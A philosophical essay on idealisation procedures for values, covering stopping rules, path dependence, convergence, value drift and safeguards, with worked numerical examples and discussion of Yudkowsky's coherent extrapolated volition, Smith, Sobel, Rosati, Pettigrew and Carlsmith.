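Slow thinking may even depend on fast thinking for its starting points. *What Is the Role of Fast Processes In Not-Justified-Inferentially Judgements?*, a set of lecture slides on moral psychology from 2024–25, argues this by analogy with physics. Before Newton, physicists in the tradition of Aristotle thought long and carefully about how objects move but still reached false conclusions, because they reasoned from how motion appeared to them, and fast mental processes produced those appearances. Such impressions can be strong without coming from experience. When psychologists asked people with no training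 in physics how a ball would travel after leaving a coiled tube, many predicted that it would keep spiralling, although nobody has seen a ball do that.

The slides also describe a short film from 1944 in which simple shapes move about. Many viewers see attacks, rescues and escapes, but they know they are watching patterns of light, so they can set the impression aside. People who lived among such shapes without knowing what they were might reflect carefully for years and work out a detailed theory of the shapes' fears and grudges, but all of that reflection would rest on their first impression that the shapes were angry.

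The argument about ethics starts from the claim that fast processes are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The cases that philosophers invent are unfamiliar, and philosophers rely on a fast process when they accept a verdict on such a case without inferring it from anything else. So someone who wants moral knowledge cannot use these verdicts as premises. The reply to the objection that philosophers think very slowly about the cases is that Aristotelian physicists also thought very slowly about theirs. According to the slides, this comparison only answers the objection and does not prove that moral judgement works the same way. Their further reason is that only a fast process could produce such a verdict.

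A defender of reflection can rightly reply that people notice when their impressions conflict, as Giovanni's do about the suit and the two children, and that they can learn to distrust an impression once they know where it came from. But knowing about a bias may not be enough to overcome it. The philosophers who said they were familiar with framing effects were swayed by the wording about as much as the others. In physics, people could also measure how objects actually moved. Without those measurements, more centuries of thought about the same impressions might only have refined the wrong theory.

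This gives people who believe in moral truth a reason to fear that a thousand years of reflection could produce elaborate but mistaken values. Subjectivists can't call the result mistaken, but they still have to accept that Fred's idealised values may only be a more detailed version of his first reactions.

### From minutes to millennia

Persson and Tinghög's participants took about ten seconds over each choice when they had to wait. The Czech replication of Paxton's study allowed two minutes, and the voters in America in One Room had a four-day weekend. Christiano's copies of Fred would think for a few days each, which is within this range, but Christiano's single long run could last a thousand years. That is more than 90,000 times as long as the weekend and about 320 million times as long as the 98 seconds that Schwitzgebel and Cushman's reflective participants typically spent on their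 first dilemma.

Short experiments may understate or overstate the effects of longer thought. Two minutes is hardly enough for anyone to revise a lifelong conviction about incest, so finding no effect in that time is weak evidence about what a year would do. A small bias could vanish over a year as the person returned to the question in different moods, or grow as they built further conclusions on it. The mere thought effect might level off after ten minutes or continue for decades.

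The philosophers' answers are limited evidence about the effects of long thought, even though many of them had spent years on these problems. They were not randomly assigned to study philosophy, and the experiment measured how they answered within a minute or two, not how their values had changed over a career. Traditions of thought such as Aristotelian physics have lasted for a thousand years, but they passed from one mind to the next, and each new student could start again with a young brain and ignore the teacher.

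## Where the thinking stops and whether it converges

Every idealisation procedure needs a rule for which stage of a person's thinking to use. Suppose Fred keeps thinking about what he wants, and someone uses his preferences to work out what is good for him. They could use his preferences after a fixed amount of thought, use them when he says he is satisfied, or ask what his preferences approach as he thinks for longer and longer.

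### A thousand years, with checkers

A fixed amount of thinking time is the easiest stopping rule to state. For example, someone might propose that what is good for Fred is whatever ten copies of him would want after thinking for a thousand years. To prevent mistakes, the copies may take a step of reasoning only if another ten copies would endorse it after thinking about that one step for a thousand years.

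If the first ten copies take one step a minute between them, they take about 526 million steps. Ten checkers together put 10,000 years of thought into each step, so checking them all takes more than five trillion years of thought. But the checkers reason in steps too, and any of those could be wrong. Checking them in the same way would multiply the work by another 526 million, and the new checkers would need checkers of their own. One can also ask why there are only ten copies, or why they stop after a thousand years, since whatever made a thousand years seem better than one also makes a million seem better still.

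None of this need worry someone who treats idealised preferences as evidence of what is good for Fred. He could stop when another century of thinking would probably teach him too little to justify the wait. But if idealised preferences constitute what is good for him, the stopping point is part of the definition. If the copies favour a life by the sea in year 1,000 and a life in the mountains in year 1,001, then the life by the sea is good for Fred only because somebody chose to stop at year 1,000.

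A subjectivist might reply that many useful words have vague limits. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, yet some men are plainly bald. This is a fair answer if the copies would say the same thing at any point between year 500 and year 5,000, but not if they keep changing their minds.

### Stopping when the person is satisfied

In Christiano's single long run, virtual Fred reports when he is ready, so nobody has to set a length of time beforehand. Letting Fred decide also seems respectful.

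People differ in how easily they are satisfied, though. A Montague who is certain on the first morning that he wants revenge would report that morning. Someone with a comforting false belief might arrange never to examine it, and so stay satisfied permanently. An anxious person might never feel ready to report, so the rule would give no answer for him. The designers could make the Montague hear the best case for peace before he reports, but then they would be choosing a minimum amount of thought and some of its content. They could instead ask when he would stop if he were better at judging when to stop, but then someone would have to decide how long this improved Montague should think before answering.

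### Ever more thought

Using a limit avoids both choosing an arbitrary number of years and the problem of the hasty Montague. Let V(n) be what Fred wants after thinking for n years. If V(n) stops changing after some year, or gets closer and closer to a single value, that value is the limit. A mistake in year 3 doesn't affect the limit as long as Fred eventually corrects it.

No finite simulation can show that Fred has reached a point after which his views won't change, because someone who has held a view for a million years could still drop it the year after. "More thought" can also mean different things. Adding ever more copies of the Montague, each thinking for a day, would never give his anger time to cool, but adding years might. So anyone who takes the limit has to say what is increasing, and different choices could lead to different answers.

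There may also be no single limit to find, even when only the years increase. Suppose that when liberty and equality conflict, Fred gives liberty a weight w between 0 and 1 and gives equality the rest. He starts at w = 0.5. He will hear two arguments, over and over, in alternation:

- L, an argument for liberty, persuades him only if w is at least 0.4, and then moves w halfway to 1.
- E, an argument for equality, persuades him only if w is at most 0.6, and then moves w halfway to 0.

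| Arguments heard so far | w if he hears L first | w if he hears E first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 (accepts L) | 0.25 (accepts E) |
| 2 | 0.75 (rejects E) | 0.25 (rejects L) |
| 3 | 0.875 (accepts L) | 0.125 (accepts E) |
| 4 | 0.875 (rejects E) | 0.125 (rejects L) |
| 19 | 0.9995 | 0.0005 |

If he hears L first, he is already too attached to liberty to accept E. Each later hearing of L halves the distance that remains, so after he has accepted it k times,

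w = 1 − (½)ᵏ⁺¹,

which approaches 1. If he hears E first, w = (½)ᵏ⁺¹ and approaches 0. The gap between the two Freds is 1 − (½)ᵏ, so it is 0.5 after one acceptance and 0.999 after ten. They started with the same values and heard the same two arguments endlessly, and more time has only driven them further apart.

The order matters for any starting weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Above 0.6, Fred always ends up at liberty, and below 0.4 he always ends up at equality. So someone who is fairly settled at the start keeps his leaning however long he thinks. The answer depends on the order only for someone who starts undecided, and he presumably had the most reason to ask for help.

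Other stopping rules do no better here. Both Freds would say that they are satisfied, and both would pass a test of whether another hearing makes almost no difference, since w hardly moves by the nineteenth argument. Asking Fred which order he prefers doesn't work either, because at 0.5 he may have no view, at 0.75 he is likely to be glad that he heard L first, and at 0.25 he is likely to be glad that he heard E first. Averaging the two end points gives 0.5, where he began, and neither of the Freds who have done the thinking accepts that.

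Fred's values can fail to converge even if he has no thresholds and is always open to both arguments. Suppose L moves w to (1 + w)/2 and E moves w to w/2. As he goes on alternating, his weight settles into a cycle, close to ⅔ after each hearing of L and close to ⅓ after each hearing of E. The order at the start makes no difference in the long run, but V(n) has no limit, and stopping at a fixed time would favour whichever argument he had heard last. He would settle down if each hearing moved him less than the one before. For example, if the nth argument he hears moves him 1/n of the way, w becomes the fraction of all the arguments so far that were for liberty, so his values depend on how many arguments of each kind someone has put in his library.

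Fred's rules are artificial, and they show only that endless thought doesn't guarantee agreement. Real people may have better ways of returning to an argument they once dismissed. But early choices often shape later ones. A man might fall in love with a woman who reads the Stoics, move to another town for her job, read Seneca, and make friends whose politics he would once have found absurd. If he had met someone else, he might have read Seneca thirty years later and been bored. The order in which philosophers considered trolley cases also affected their judgments, at least over a few minutes.

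### Comparing whole lives

Fred needs more than arguments to know what his possible lives would be like. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) describes many people's ideal of a "birds-eye point of view" from which they could take in all their possible lives and choose well among them, but she doubts that such a view is possible. Sobel (1994) shares this doubt in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* and concludes that defining well-being by fully informed preferences is unworkable.

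Shemmer summarises their shared objection. To be fully informed, Fred would have to know how an event feels to people living each of the lives open to him, and he could know this only by experiencing it as they do. To decide which way of experiencing it is best, he would have to compare them, and so occupy all the points of view at once. But having one point of view excludes having another that conflicts with it. For example, an evening of silence may be peaceful to a monk and tedious to a sailor. If Fred finds it a little peaceful and a little tedious, he has a third point of view and no longer knows what it is like for either of them. Shemmer thinks the objection succeeds against full-information theories as usually stated, but that one reading of Railton's theory escapes it.

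Fred could lead the lives one after another, but then the order matters again, and ten lives can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. If he entered the monastery after thirty years at sea, he would learn what it is like to be a monk who used to be a sailor.

Sobel considers giving Fred amnesia between lives, so that his memories of one life don't affect how he experiences the next. But Fred still has to compare the lives at the end, when he remembers the monk's contentment but also has memories of foreign ports that the monk never had. Fred could instead score each life before he forgets it, but if the monk gives his life nine out of ten and the sailor gives his eight, nobody has shown that they use the same scale. Rosati mentions that the philosopher Allan Gibbard defends an old view, which he finds in Sidgwick among others, that the difficulty of comparing different people's welfare arises just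 as much within one person.

Even a mind large enough to hold everything would face a further difficulty. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel argues that the limitations a full-information theory removes play a fundamental part in how people are able to value things. Someone may treasure a marriage partly because he has only one life to spend on it. If he remembered a hundred other marriages, he would know more about marriage but might no longer be able to care about this one in the same way.

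A common reply is that Sobel and Rosati ask for too much precision. People can compare two flavours of ice cream without tasting both at once, and can easily tell that a day with a good book is better than a day of attacks by angry baboons. Perhaps Fred could compare his lives two at a time and use a points system to resolve any preferences that run in a circle. This is enough to rank many lives roughly, and a rough ranking is still useful if it is only evidence of what is good for Fred. But the easy comparison between the book and the baboons doesn't show that Fred can compare the monk's life with the sailor's. And if his ranking constitutes what is good for him, there is no separate answer for it to approximate.

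*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* gives up the single viewpoint. It holds that how good a life is for someone depends on how they feel about it while leading it, and that how they would have felt about it had they never led it is irrelevant. It also rejects the idea that a person's preference between two lives determines which is better for them. So the monk's life could be good for Fred even if the sailor would have hated it. This removes the need to be a monk and a sailor at once, but it makes the problem of the two scales more pressing, since somebody still has to compare the monk's satisfaction with the sailor's. It also has trouble with the pill that would make Fred delighted with empty boxes, because he would feel very good about that life while leading it.

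A more modest answer is that some lives can't be ranked against each other. If some well-informed versions of Fred recommend the monastery and others the sea, perhaps neither life is better for him. A theory that ranked every pair of lives might be more precise than the subject allows. This seems a sensible view of Sobel's problem, and it means even a very good idealisation procedure may leave Fred with several answers.

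### Would everyone agree in the end?

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith held that a state of the world is desirable in itself only if everyone whose beliefs and desires were immune to reasoned criticism would desire it. He once hoped for this agreement among everyone, which is much more than agreement between versions of the same person. Smith (2024) looks back on the argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*.

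Smith needed this agreement to hold among all possible ideal reasoners, because agreement among actual people could be a coincidence. Suppose everyone who exists happens to want only as much pleasure as possible. People in another possible world might all want something else, and then different things would be desirable there. Smith wanted to avoid that kind of relativism.

He expected this because, in his view, a coherent person's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, so arguments that improved those beliefs would also change the desires. He thought that as religion's influence declined and people became better at critical thinking, more of them would respond to good arguments and give up convictions that the arguments did not support. In the end, ideal reasoners would have the same beliefs about what is desirable, and so the same desires.

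Smith now considers this argument a failure. To explain why, he imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds grounds for rejecting them, and reaches reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, and Shcanlon a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. If only one of them is an ideal reasoner, the other must have started from bad premises. But Smith cannot define bad premises as those that lead away from what is truly desirable, because the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is truly desirable. In 1994 he had said that reasoners with bad premises were guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now accepts that he could not define either fault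 without first assuming which philosopher was right.

Fred needs to agree only with himself on other runs, not with every possible reasoner. But Shinger and Shcanlon could be two runs of the same student, who read different books in his first year on each run, and the problem would be the same. Someone who thinks one of the students went wrong needs a standard other than the end point of the thinking.

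Smith now looks for that standard in the nature of agency. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for ranking their members. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in getting its nourishment from its host. He argues that "agent" is such a kind, and that the best agents most reliably have and use the capacities to know the world and to act on what they have reason to do. He hopes to use this standard to derive moral obligations that hold for every agent capable of reflection, without starting from anyone's moral beliefs. If he succeeds, Shinger and Shcanlon will have something to check their conclusions against. But that check would come from the argument about agency, which does not support the hope that people who merely go on adjusting their principles and judgements will converge.

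Theories that base morality on a group of idealised advisers face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether such advisers could still disagree about how to rank the options after idealisation. If they could, the theory also needs a way to combine their rankings.

### Keeping options open

Yudkowsky allowed for this kind of disagreement when he distinguished spread, where a volition is unpredictable, from muddle, where it contradicts itself. The Freds who heard L and E in different orders show spread without muddle, since each ends up with a consistent view. The open-minded Fred is closer to muddle because each argument turns him against the view he has just adopted, even though somebody who knows the schedule of arguments can predict exactly what he will want.

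Spread can come from true randomness, from facts that nobody knows, or from calculations too hard to finish. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who studies for years until he can write the code for an AI. Yudkowsky expects that different possible courses of Fred's life would produce different AIs. Idealisation can also increase spread, because a person who is unsure what kind of person to be may be unsure about many later decisions. But it may instead reduce spread, as when someone who can't decide between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were nicer.

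Yudkowsky's rule is to leave options open where spread is large. He later explained that "coherent" in his theory means the AI should act only on the coherent parts of a person's extrapolated volition, not that the whole volition will be coherent. He added that where thinking could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable routes to each of them open. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone, after extrapolation, might want not to become paperclips, even if they disagree about other things.

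His plan also makes it easier to stop something than to bring it about. The AI needs less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer people into one, and spread weakens a "yes" faster than it weakens a "no". This is a cautious way to treat the ancient wood that Fred wants to clear for a house. Because Fred can still clear the wood later but cannot bring it back, the AI can leave it standing if some of his likely future selves would be appalled, without deciding how their horror compares with other selves' pleasure in the house.

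However, waiting is not always neutral. If Fred puts off deciding whether to have children, he will eventually be too old to have them, and if he keeps open the options of joining a monastery and starting a family, he may spend ten years with neither. Waiting also does not remove path dependence. If Fred is undecided between liberty and equality and leaves the matter open, his eventual view will depend on which argument he hears first.

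### Acting on agreement, or choosing a self

Versions of Fred with opposite values can still agree on a lot. Suppose three policies differ in how much liberty and equality they provide, and each version of Fred scores a policy as w × liberty + (1 − w) × equality, where w is the weight he gives to liberty.

| Policy | Liberty | Equality | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
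| A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |

Both extreme Freds prefer A to B, so the actual Fred can rule out B without knowing which of them he would become. They disagree about A and C, and at his present weight he is indifferent between those two options. Agreement among end points lets him avoid some mistakes but doesn't give him a complete ranking. Similarly, it is very unlikely that many of Fred's idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, however much they differ on other subjects.

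The rule depends on which end points count. If it requires unanimity, a single run in a million that leaves the person devoted to eating bricks could block a conclusion that every other run reaches. Ignoring rare runs would avoid this, but it requires choosing how rare is too rare, and a run's frequency depends on which orders of books, arguments and meals the designers decided to try.

Many people's ideal selves also disagree about their hardest decisions. Suppose Nora cares a great deal about the environment and also wants health, friends and interesting work. With full information and perfect coherence, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or a banker who invests in clean energy. She might even become a violent saboteur, and a subjectivist can't rule this out just because it is wrong by some independent standard.

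Perhaps the best self is the one that preserves most of Nora's present values, though which self that is could depend on whether she counts them by number, by strength or by how long she has held them. Relying on her present values also needs a defence, because the reason for idealising them was that they may be mistaken.

Her ideal selves could vote, as in the parliament, but the voting rule may then decide the outcome. Suppose nine of them rank the three peaceful careers:

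- Four prefer banking, then conservation, then biology.
- Three prefer biology, then conservation, then banking.
- Two prefer conservation, then biology, then banking.

If the career with the most first choices wins, Nora should be a banker, although five of the nine selves put banking last. If each self gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, conservation wins with 11 points, and the other careers get 8 each. Nora could also reasonably ask why she should care about the result of a calculation she could never carry out, especially when selves who agree on a career may have incompatible reasons for it.

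Another proposal is that the actual Nora should do what her chosen ideal self would want her to do, where the chosen self is the one she would decide to become if she could look over all of them. That self acts like a trustee, who looks after Nora's interests without having to follow her present wishes. People already do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they would not like the person it would make them. Rosati objects that full-information theories cannot properly handle the question of what kind of person to be, because they identify people with their current motives. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals are among their motives. If so, Nora can use her ideals to choose which self to become.

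The actual Nora can make the final choice even though she is badly informed, because idealisation has already removed the options that rest on ignorance or confusion, and only her own preference is left to decide between the rest. One worry is that she could follow the biologist's advice on Monday and the banker's on Friday without ever disobeying an ideal self. But Friday's ideal selves are improved versions of a Nora who has already committed herself and paid her fees. If an idealised banker takes account of that and still recommends banking, she may have good reason to switch.

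Giving Nora the choice settles what she should do only if there is a fact about which self she would choose. If she would pick the biologist after a walk on the beach and the banker after reading about a failed conservation project, her choice depends on the order of her experiences too.

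## How far idealised values can drift from the original ones

Nora can picture herself as a biologist or a banker and understand why someone would want to be either. But thinking for much longer may lead a person to values that would horrify their original self, or that their original self could not understand at all. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance. A wish is more distant if it would be harder to explain to the person as they are now, or if the steps that led to it are less firm.

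Yudkowsky measures distance from the person's actual decision, which he calls ground zero. At a short distance, the person would readily agree with the result once somebody explained it, as Fred would agree that he wants box B. At a medium distance, they would find it obvious only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, no explanation works, and the person can't make enough sense of the result to be outraged by it.

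Yudkowsky's example of a medium distance is Fred, who plans to kill Steve and would need years to outgrow the hatred behind the plan. At first Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody, but his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger even after he learns that such beings are a myth. Yudkowsky suspects that people who routinely edited their own minds would consider this a short distance, because Fred could remove the hatred in the morning and regret his plan by lunchtime. Distance therefore depends partly on what people are familiar with, so the same change of values could seem closer to a later generation.

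### Correcting values and replacing them

A large distance between someone's idealised and original values doesn't show that anything has gone wrong. Suppose Fred wants the children on his islands to survive a fever. If he knew more, he would want everyone to boil their drinking water. Somebody would first have to teach him about microbes, which might take months, but he would still want the children to survive.

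Values can also drift, meaning that further thinking replaces them without correcting a mistake in them, and even a small change can be drift. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and a job in conservation. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction. She knows that people's values tend to adjust to their work, and that she would probably value conformity more if she joined the police. Aneri can easily understand this later self, who would only have a stronger form of her current preference, but police work would not have shown her that her old balance was wrong.

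Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does, and he expects that spending time with her would change him. The shift is about as small as Aneri's, but Giang wants it. Whether the change would correct a mistake or only give him different values depends on whether his wish about what to value outranks his present values.

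Large changes can be harder to classify. The forum post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* imagines a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. In other circumstances, the same man might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared only about understanding reality. The post argues that neither set of values is what he "really" wants. It also raises the question of how much an educated person's new desires serve their old goals, and how much they are a side effect of the education.

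One reader replied that the hunter's priorities need not change fundamentally, because hunting and mathematics may both be means to something else. Mathematics could give him more of what he loved if he tracked animals because it was a difficult puzzle that won him respect, but not if he did it to be in the forest at dawn. To know whether his values have drifted, a person has to know which things he valued for their own sake, and he may never have had a reason to ask himself.

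### Two hundred small steps

A person can approve of every change in their values and still end up somewhere they would have refused to go. Suppose Ruth gives a relative 100 times as much weight as a stranger, so she would save her sister rather than 99 strangers. During idealisation she considers a series of proposals, each of which would cut this ratio by 2%, and she accepts them all. After k proposals, the ratio is

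100 × 0.98ᵏ.

| Proposals accepted | How many strangers a relative counts for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 98 |
| 35 | 49.3 |
| 100 | 13.3 |
| 200 | 1.8 |
| 228 | just under 1 |
| 300 | 0.23 |

At a ratio of 98 to 1, Ruth would hardly notice a difference in how she lives. After 200 proposals, she would let her sister die to save two strangers. The original Ruth would think this monstrous and would reject it if someone proposed it all at once. Each Ruth along the way accepts the next ratio, but it does not follow that the original Ruth accepts the final one.

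The original Ruth understands the final ratio, so the distance is not long in Yudkowsky's sense. It seems to be medium, because she needs a lot of argument before the result looks obvious. But she would fit that description whether the 200 proposals had educated her or worn her down.

In one version, Ruth learns something each time. She meets a stranger who has a sister of her own, or notices that she can't explain why her cousin counts for so much when she has never liked him. In another version, she agrees each time because 2% seems too little to argue about. The numbers are the same in both versions, so we can't tell from them whether Ruth has grown morally or lost something she was right to value.

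If she would also accept proposals to raise the ratio by 2%, 200 of them would take her from 100 to about 5,250, and where she ends up depends on who makes the proposals. If she accepts the cuts but refuses the increases, something about the proposals' content must be persuading her. This could be a good reason or, for example, guilt that one of her teachers left her with.

The table also continues past equality, with a stranger counting for slightly more than Ruth's sister after 228 proposals and about four times as much after 300. Someone who believes in treating everyone equally would call the first 227 steps progress and the 229th a mistake, although it is the same size as the others and Ruth may accept it just as readily. To make that judgement, they have to use their own view of how much a sister should count.

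### A mind the size of a galaxy

Ruth can at least say what has happened to her values. Carlsmith imagines an ideal adviser who is a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, because he doubts that anything like a human brain could hold the "full information" that philosophers often give such advisers. The adviser shows the ordinary Carlsmith his favourite world, where light bounces in very complicated patterns between tiny machines that resemble mirrors. The machines are computing something for which the ordinary Carlsmith has no concept. The adviser says it is a bit like happiness and tries comparing it to abstract jazz. When the ordinary Carlsmith asks whether it is conscious, the nearest short answer is probably no.

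Suppose the ordinary Carlsmith can create either this world or one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. He understands what is good about the puppies, but his adviser tells him that choosing them would be an absurdly serious mistake.

Carlsmith would agree with the adviser if he went through the same changes, but he might also come to agree with the results of changes that nobody would call an improvement. Perhaps the machines are the best possible form of something he has always wanted, in which case he is like Fred before Fred learnt about boiling water. But Fred can eventually count how many children survive the fever, while Carlsmith can't make a similar check because he doesn't know which of his present values the machines are supposed to serve.

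He also asks what an ant would value if it had full information. One could presumably add memory, language and reasoning to an ant until it had opinions about art, but it seems odd to treat those opinions as what the ant wanted all along. Carlsmith similarly doubts that someone deciding whether to put down their dog should consult a galaxy-sized mind that used to be the dog.

A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggested that people designing a paradise for dogs might make them immortal and more intelligent, remove their urge to dominate one another, and perhaps teach them to make art. The dogs probably wouldn't complain afterwards. But the commenter admitted that this was a human ideal applied to dogs, since a dog actually wants to lead the pack and gorge on raw meat. Another reader warned that even if the dogs didn't complain later, that wouldn't mean they would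 willingly choose the changes.

Yudkowsky has a related worry about babies. A six-month-old does not aim to become an adult; its parents and genes push it in that direction. A procedure based only on the baby's own wishes might instead turn it into an extremely capable infant, and most people would not think that had helped it.

We can test whose values an idealisation procedure brings out by varying the original mind and the designers separately. Suppose designers enhance an ant until it has opinions about art. If a different ant would have ended up with the same opinions, but different designers would have produced other opinions, the result reflects the designers. Fred contributes much more than an ant does, because he already has hopes, principles and some idea of what counts as a good argument. But his share could shrink as the designers add to his mind, and nobody has said how large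 it must be for the resulting values to remain his.

### Advisers who look down on ordinary life

Large changes can also affect what an adviser thinks of the person they are advising. Sobel worried that an adviser used to near perfection might decide that the person would be better off dead. One explanation, from research on gains and losses, is that people tend to judge outcomes by comparison with what they are used to, and typically feel a loss about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as an equal gain.

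Suppose a life worth 0 is no better than no life, Fred's life is worth 40, and the adviser is used to a life worth 100. Fred's life would be a drop of 60 for the adviser, which feels like −135 if losses count 2.25 times as much. If the adviser mistakenly treats death as neutral, at 0, it looks better than Fred's life. But death would be a drop of 100, or −225 on the same scale, so an adviser who judged both options from the same starting point would not recommend it.

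The designers could avoid this by having the adviser score outcomes directly, using accurate knowledge of how Fred reacts to his own life. The adviser would know that a good dinner delights Fred, even if it would bore a mind that remembers better ones. Someone might also reply that an adviser with such high standards should recommend improving Fred instead of killing him. That would be sensible if somebody could improve him, but it doesn't tell Fred what is good for him in the life he has.

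It also helps to ask, as Railton does, what the adviser would want the actual person to want. A commenter on *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* said that someone can recommend a film without wanting to see it again. Similarly, an adviser who has lost interest in ordinary dinners can still want Fred to enjoy his.

The device stops the adviser's needs from being passed on to Fred, but not the adviser's values. If the hunter's adviser has become a vegetarian mathematician, he may want the hunter to stop killing animals and take up geometry. He can know exactly what it is like to be the hunter and still give this advice, because he now thinks hunting is wrong and geometry is wonderful. Even an adviser without contempt could therefore recommend a life that has little to do with what the hunter cares about.

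### A good that can move its owner

Many philosophers think that something can't be good for a person if it couldn't possibly affect what they want. Rosati, for example, holds that a person's good must be something they could care about. Loeb traces the appeal of full-information theories to two intuitions, roughly that a person's good should be able to motivate them and that they may not yet know what it is. Loeb thinks the theories should be rejected, partly because no single theory can do justice to both intuitions.

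As the adviser learns more, they become less likely to overlook something, but they may also become more likely to recommend things that don't appeal to the actual person. Murphy likens Sobel's doubts about full information to an older complaint that the imaginary people who choose principles of justice in Rawls's theory are too abstract, and too detached from the particular contexts that make it possible to decide anything.

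How much the demand excludes depends on what "able to move them" means. If the person must care straight away, the demand is too strict, because Fred doesn't yet care about boiling water. A severely depressed person may also care about nothing for a while, though some things would still be good for them. If the person need only care after some change or other, the demand excludes nothing, since a pill might make anyone care about paperclips.

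A middle version requires that the person could come to care about something by seeing how it connects with what they already care about. Fred passes this test easily when someone explains the fever. Carlsmith's mirrors fail it, at least until someone explains them better. Ruth's final ratio may well pass, because she always gave strangers some weight and could come to give them more. So this requirement can help exclude ideals that are wholly alien to a person, but it does little to rule out gradual changes in how much weight they give to things they already value.

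### Giving earlier selves a veto

Several safeguards would limit drift more directly. Each should also handle a case from Arbital in which the ancient Greeks tell a superintelligence what to do. They would have had it promote personal virtues, such as a glorious death in battle. Many Greeks also owned slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. A safeguard that kept their values unchanged would have prevented changes that almost everyone now regards as moral progress.

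The most obvious safeguard is to let the original person reject the result. This would protect Ruth's sister, since the original Ruth would veto 1.8 to 1, but it would also have let Greek slave-owners veto the abolition of slavery. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Abolitionists might have welcomed the end of slavery, but he thinks most of them would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

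He thinks something about the future is similarly bound to horrify people today, because things will get better and later generations may regard some of our normal practices as crimes, such as keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If he is right, horror is weak evidence that values have drifted, though this argument is not very reassuring when it comes from someone who wants to change those values.

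Pettigrew gives examples on both sides. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants to study physics, and few people would let her younger self forbid it. Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give 10% of his pension payments to effective charities once he retires. He now wants the money to go to these charities, but he expects to prefer giving it to his children when he retires. Signing would give his present self a veto over his older self. Fernando's values would move towards his family, while Ruth's move away from hers. Someone who favours a veto in only one of these cases is probably relying on a view about how much families should count.

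The outcome also depends on who holds the veto. Slavery would have continued if only slave-owners had one, but if the people they enslaved had one too, they could have blocked any plan that kept them enslaved. This makes the Greek case easier than Ruth's, because some people at the time already wanted the change. Strangers would likewise vote for Ruth to care about them more, but a theory about what is good for Ruth can't simply count their votes as hers.

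Yudkowsky considers a weaker arrangement in which a "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, sees the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. Such a judge could stop a disaster without being able to redesign the future to suit himself. But a tolerant person from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000. Yudkowsky leaves open whether the plan needs a judge.

### Limits and explanations

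A cap on total change allows small steps but limits how far they can add up. Suppose Ruth's ratio may not fall below 50 to 1. After 34 proposals it is 50.3 to 1. The 35th would lower it to 49.3 to 1, so the cap blocks that proposal.

The cap blocks the 35th proposal whether or not it is a good one. Under the same cap, a Greek who gave a slave's interests a hundredth of the weight of a citizen's could have raised this only to a fiftieth. The designers could choose a looser cap, but to decide how loose, they need to know how badly mistaken the original values might be. They could also let each later self set a new cap at half the current ratio. After six renewals, Ruth's ratio would be about 1.6 to 1, even lower than after 200 proposals.

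Another safeguard is to explain each change to the person before making it. Yudkowsky thinks that in ordinary life, a friend helping Fred shouldn't go beyond what Fred would readily agree to. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept that, because people are bad at predicting what others would want after more thought and are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. But he does not apply this rule to a genie that could grant any wish. In his view, a genie that explained the danger of a fatal wish and then granted it anyway would not have helped Fred.

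Ruth can receive an explanation at every step and still reach 1.8 to 1. The designers could instead explain the final result to the original Ruth. If she must agree with it at once, this is another veto. If she only has to understand it, the requirement doesn't block the result, because she already understands it. If she gets years of argument before she answers, the explanation may change her values, so that the person who agrees is no longer the one the safeguard was meant to protect.

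Requiring only that a person could understand the argument works better for the Greeks and for Carlsmith. A Greek slave-owner could have followed an argument that slaves suffer as he would, even if he rejected the conclusion. Carlsmith can't follow any argument for the mirrors. Yudkowsky says he could imagine handing the world over to a wish that nobody now understands, but he would want a reason that people do understand. Carlsmith's adviser might supply one by showing that his own judgement had been excellent on every question the ordinary Carlsmith could check. That record would be a better reason to trust the adviser's competence than to trust that the two of them still valued the same things.

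### Warnings and commands

Yudkowsky's rule that it should be easier to stop something than to bring it about is also a safeguard, because it lets our distant future selves warn us more easily than command us. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason we can understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying existing cheesecakes.

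As with Fred's ancient wood, this seems sensible when waiting does little harm. The rule would also stop Carlsmith from covering the world in mirrors based on an explanation about jazz.

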